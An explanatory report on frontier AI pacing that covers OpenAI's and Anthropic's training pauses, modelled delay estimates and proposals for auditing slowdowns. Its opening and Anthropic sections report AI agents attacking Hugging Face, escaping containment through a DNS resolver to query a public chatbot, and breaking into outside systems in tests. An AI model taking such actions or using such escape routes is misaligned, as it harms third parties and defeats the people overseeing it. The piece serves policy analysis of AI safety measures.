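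On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the stoppage included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

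OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely during training. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a developer with a fixed number of chips could run about a sixth less of that activity. Over a year, this could reduce OpenAI's research by more than the two-week halt did.

The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. It would resume once it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps.

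The September pause also covered testing and the use of tools by those models. But Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that four days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released a new model, which it had rated "critical" for its hacking abilities. On 23 October OpenAI said that training had resumed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This second pause had lasted about four weeks.

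Nobody appears to have measured how much the two pauses will delay OpenAI's next models. The company wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Customers could not easily detect a delay, because a company can keep selling its existing models while training is paused.

### Anthropic's delays

In February 2026 Firstpost reported that Anthropic was no longer bound by its earlier commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

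Anthropic slowed some of its training that spring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks it was using. It also paused the riskier tasks for several weeks over the summer, after its models broke into outside systems in tests.

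Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

On 30 November Amodei announced three further steps, alongside his proposals for legislation:

1. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
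2. It would hold back new frontier models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.
3. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic delayed training to allow time to align the next model better and to protect its weights, since anyone who steals the weights has the model. No incident prompted the delay.

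The hold on releases affects customers directly but does little to slow research, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model itself. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a similar objection to any scheme that only blocks dangerous releases. A company may keep discovering better training methods, and a thief could steal them even if the company never uses them to build a dangerous model.

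### From six weeks to two or three days

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has built a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development.

In that model, capability depends on the computing power used for training and on how efficient the training methods are. Better methods come from researchers, experiments, and increasingly AI systems that do some of the research. As those systems improve, they find better methods faster. The group runs the model many times with different assumptions about, for example, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and reports the middle result.

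The six-week delay to the large training run amounts to only a few days of overall delay, mainly because research continues. Anthropic can still test new methods on smaller models and improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. It can then apply what it learns to the large run when that starts in January. Dangerous capabilities may also come from a later model, and the late start of this run need not delay that model's training by six weeks.

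What Anthropic loses is six weeks of help from the new model. The formula for a waiting period gives a rough idea of how little that might be. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the existing ones do, having it 42 days later costs

42 × (1 − 1/1.06) = 2.4 days

of research. The 6 percent is an illustration, not one of the group's inputs. If the new model made research 50 percent faster, the same delay would cost 14 days.

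Lifland thinks the published figure is slightly too low. It also covers only the delayed training run. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the research itself. The figure would be much too low if progress depended mostly on larger training runs and the company could not make up the lost time.

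A more basic criticism is that counting days leaves out what Anthropic does with them. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of a model, the benefit could be much larger than three days of delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives. A company could give up six weeks of its lead and delay the danger by only three days.

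### What longer restrictions might achieve

The 14-day wait could do more than the training delay because it applies again to every new model. Dewi Gould and J Bostock, who ran the AI Futures model separately, explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

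*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting capabilities research directly. Companies would limit how much of their computing power they use to make models more capable, and use the rest for customers and safety research.

| Restriction | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
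| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
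| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | Larsen and Dean |

These figures are rough. Lifland used the same model as Gould and Bostock, so the broad agreement between their results does not show that the model is right.

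Only the cap comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day promise is so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

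### A six-month pause with a rival close behind

A complete halt would avoid the problem of continuing research, but a rival may keep going. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its closest rival, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the leader stops all work on more capable models for six months, the rival catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the leader restarts.

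The best model in the world therefore stops improving for four months, then improves at the usual speed with a different leader. In the last two months of the pause, the original leader falls behind without slowing the frontier any further. In general, the delay is as long as the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

However, the rival may depend on the leader, either by training on the outputs of the leader's models or by learning from its published research. Suppose the rival advances at half speed when it has nothing to copy. If the leader's best model is on sale, the rival can copy it and slows down only once it has caught up. If the leader has never released its best model, the rival slows down immediately and doesn't catch up during the pause.

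The leader might also stop training but continue its research. If research without large training runs produces two-thirds of the usual progress, after six months the leader will have four months of improvements to put into its next model. The table doesn't include the time needed to train that model.

| Situation | How long the frontier stands still | How late the frontier is after the pause | Who leads after the pause |
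|---|---|---|---|
| The leader stops alone | 4 months | 4 months | The rival, by 2 months |
| The rival relies on copying, and the leader's best model is on sale | 4 months | 5 months | The rival, by 1 month |
| The rival relies on copying, and the leader's best model is unreleased | 6 months | 6 months | The leader, by 1 month |
| All leading developers stop, and the nearest outsider is 9 months behind | 6 months | 6 months | The same developers, now 3 months ahead of the outsider |
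| The leader stops training alone but continues research | 4 months | 2 months | The leader, by 2 months |

Continuing research protects the leader's position but halves the delay. If every leading developer did the same, the frontier would stand still for six months, then jump forward to only two months behind where it would otherwise have been.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang. A company that breaks the pact can use it to catch up very quickly, and if someone leaks or steals the unused methods, developers elsewhere speed up too. Larsen et al. still think a temporary limit is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good.

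### Chinese developers and open models

If all the leading American developers joined a pause, the closest competitors outside it would probably be Chinese. Amodei wrote in November that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, near the low end of that range.

If American developers stopped for a year, the length of the delay would depend on their lead over Chinese developers. With a seven-month lead, the frontier would not advance for seven months, and the Americans would restart five months behind. With a twelve-month lead, it would not advance all year, and Chinese developers would draw level at the end. With a four-month lead, the shortest that Epoch AI found, the delay would last four months, and the Americans would restart eight months behind.

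These calculations may exaggerate how fast Chinese developers would advance with no one to follow. Once they had caught up, distillation would no longer help them, and they would have to find new methods while export licences limited their supply of chips. But the American lead may also be shrinking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American developers and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, where models that anyone can download are closing the gap.

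Downloadable models also limit a pause, because a Chinese developer that agreed to stop could not recall the copies other people already had. People with enough chips could keep improving their copies through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's best pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning and similar methods. They mean frontier models, so an older downloadable model might fall short.

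Lifland concludes that a safe slowdown would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

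The disagreement is partly about how much time safety needs. A lead of 6 to 12 months is enough for a 60-day wait, but not for the years that Lifland thinks researchers need.

### What inspectors would have to check

Larsen and Dean propose verifying a slowdown by having companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for other research, including safety. After the change, it uses 19 percent for capabilities research and 51 percent to serve customers.

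An auditor would have to know both how many chips were running and what each computing job was for. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and a company might describe capabilities research as safety work. But this kind of audit would detect continuing research that a check limited to large training runs would miss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity are generally more capable, so developers would promise not to go below a certain level until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. An outside body could test every company's models on the same texts.

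Larsen and colleagues favour the idea but warn that companies could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would probably notice that trick, but they would have to examine the company's training methods and data to catch subtler ones.

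Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants outside groups to start developing these measurements now, including measurements of how much AI research is already automated. American developers could let auditors in voluntarily. China would have to agree to let inspectors into its data centres. Satellite images would be a poor substitute because they can show a data centre's size but not what its chips are doing.
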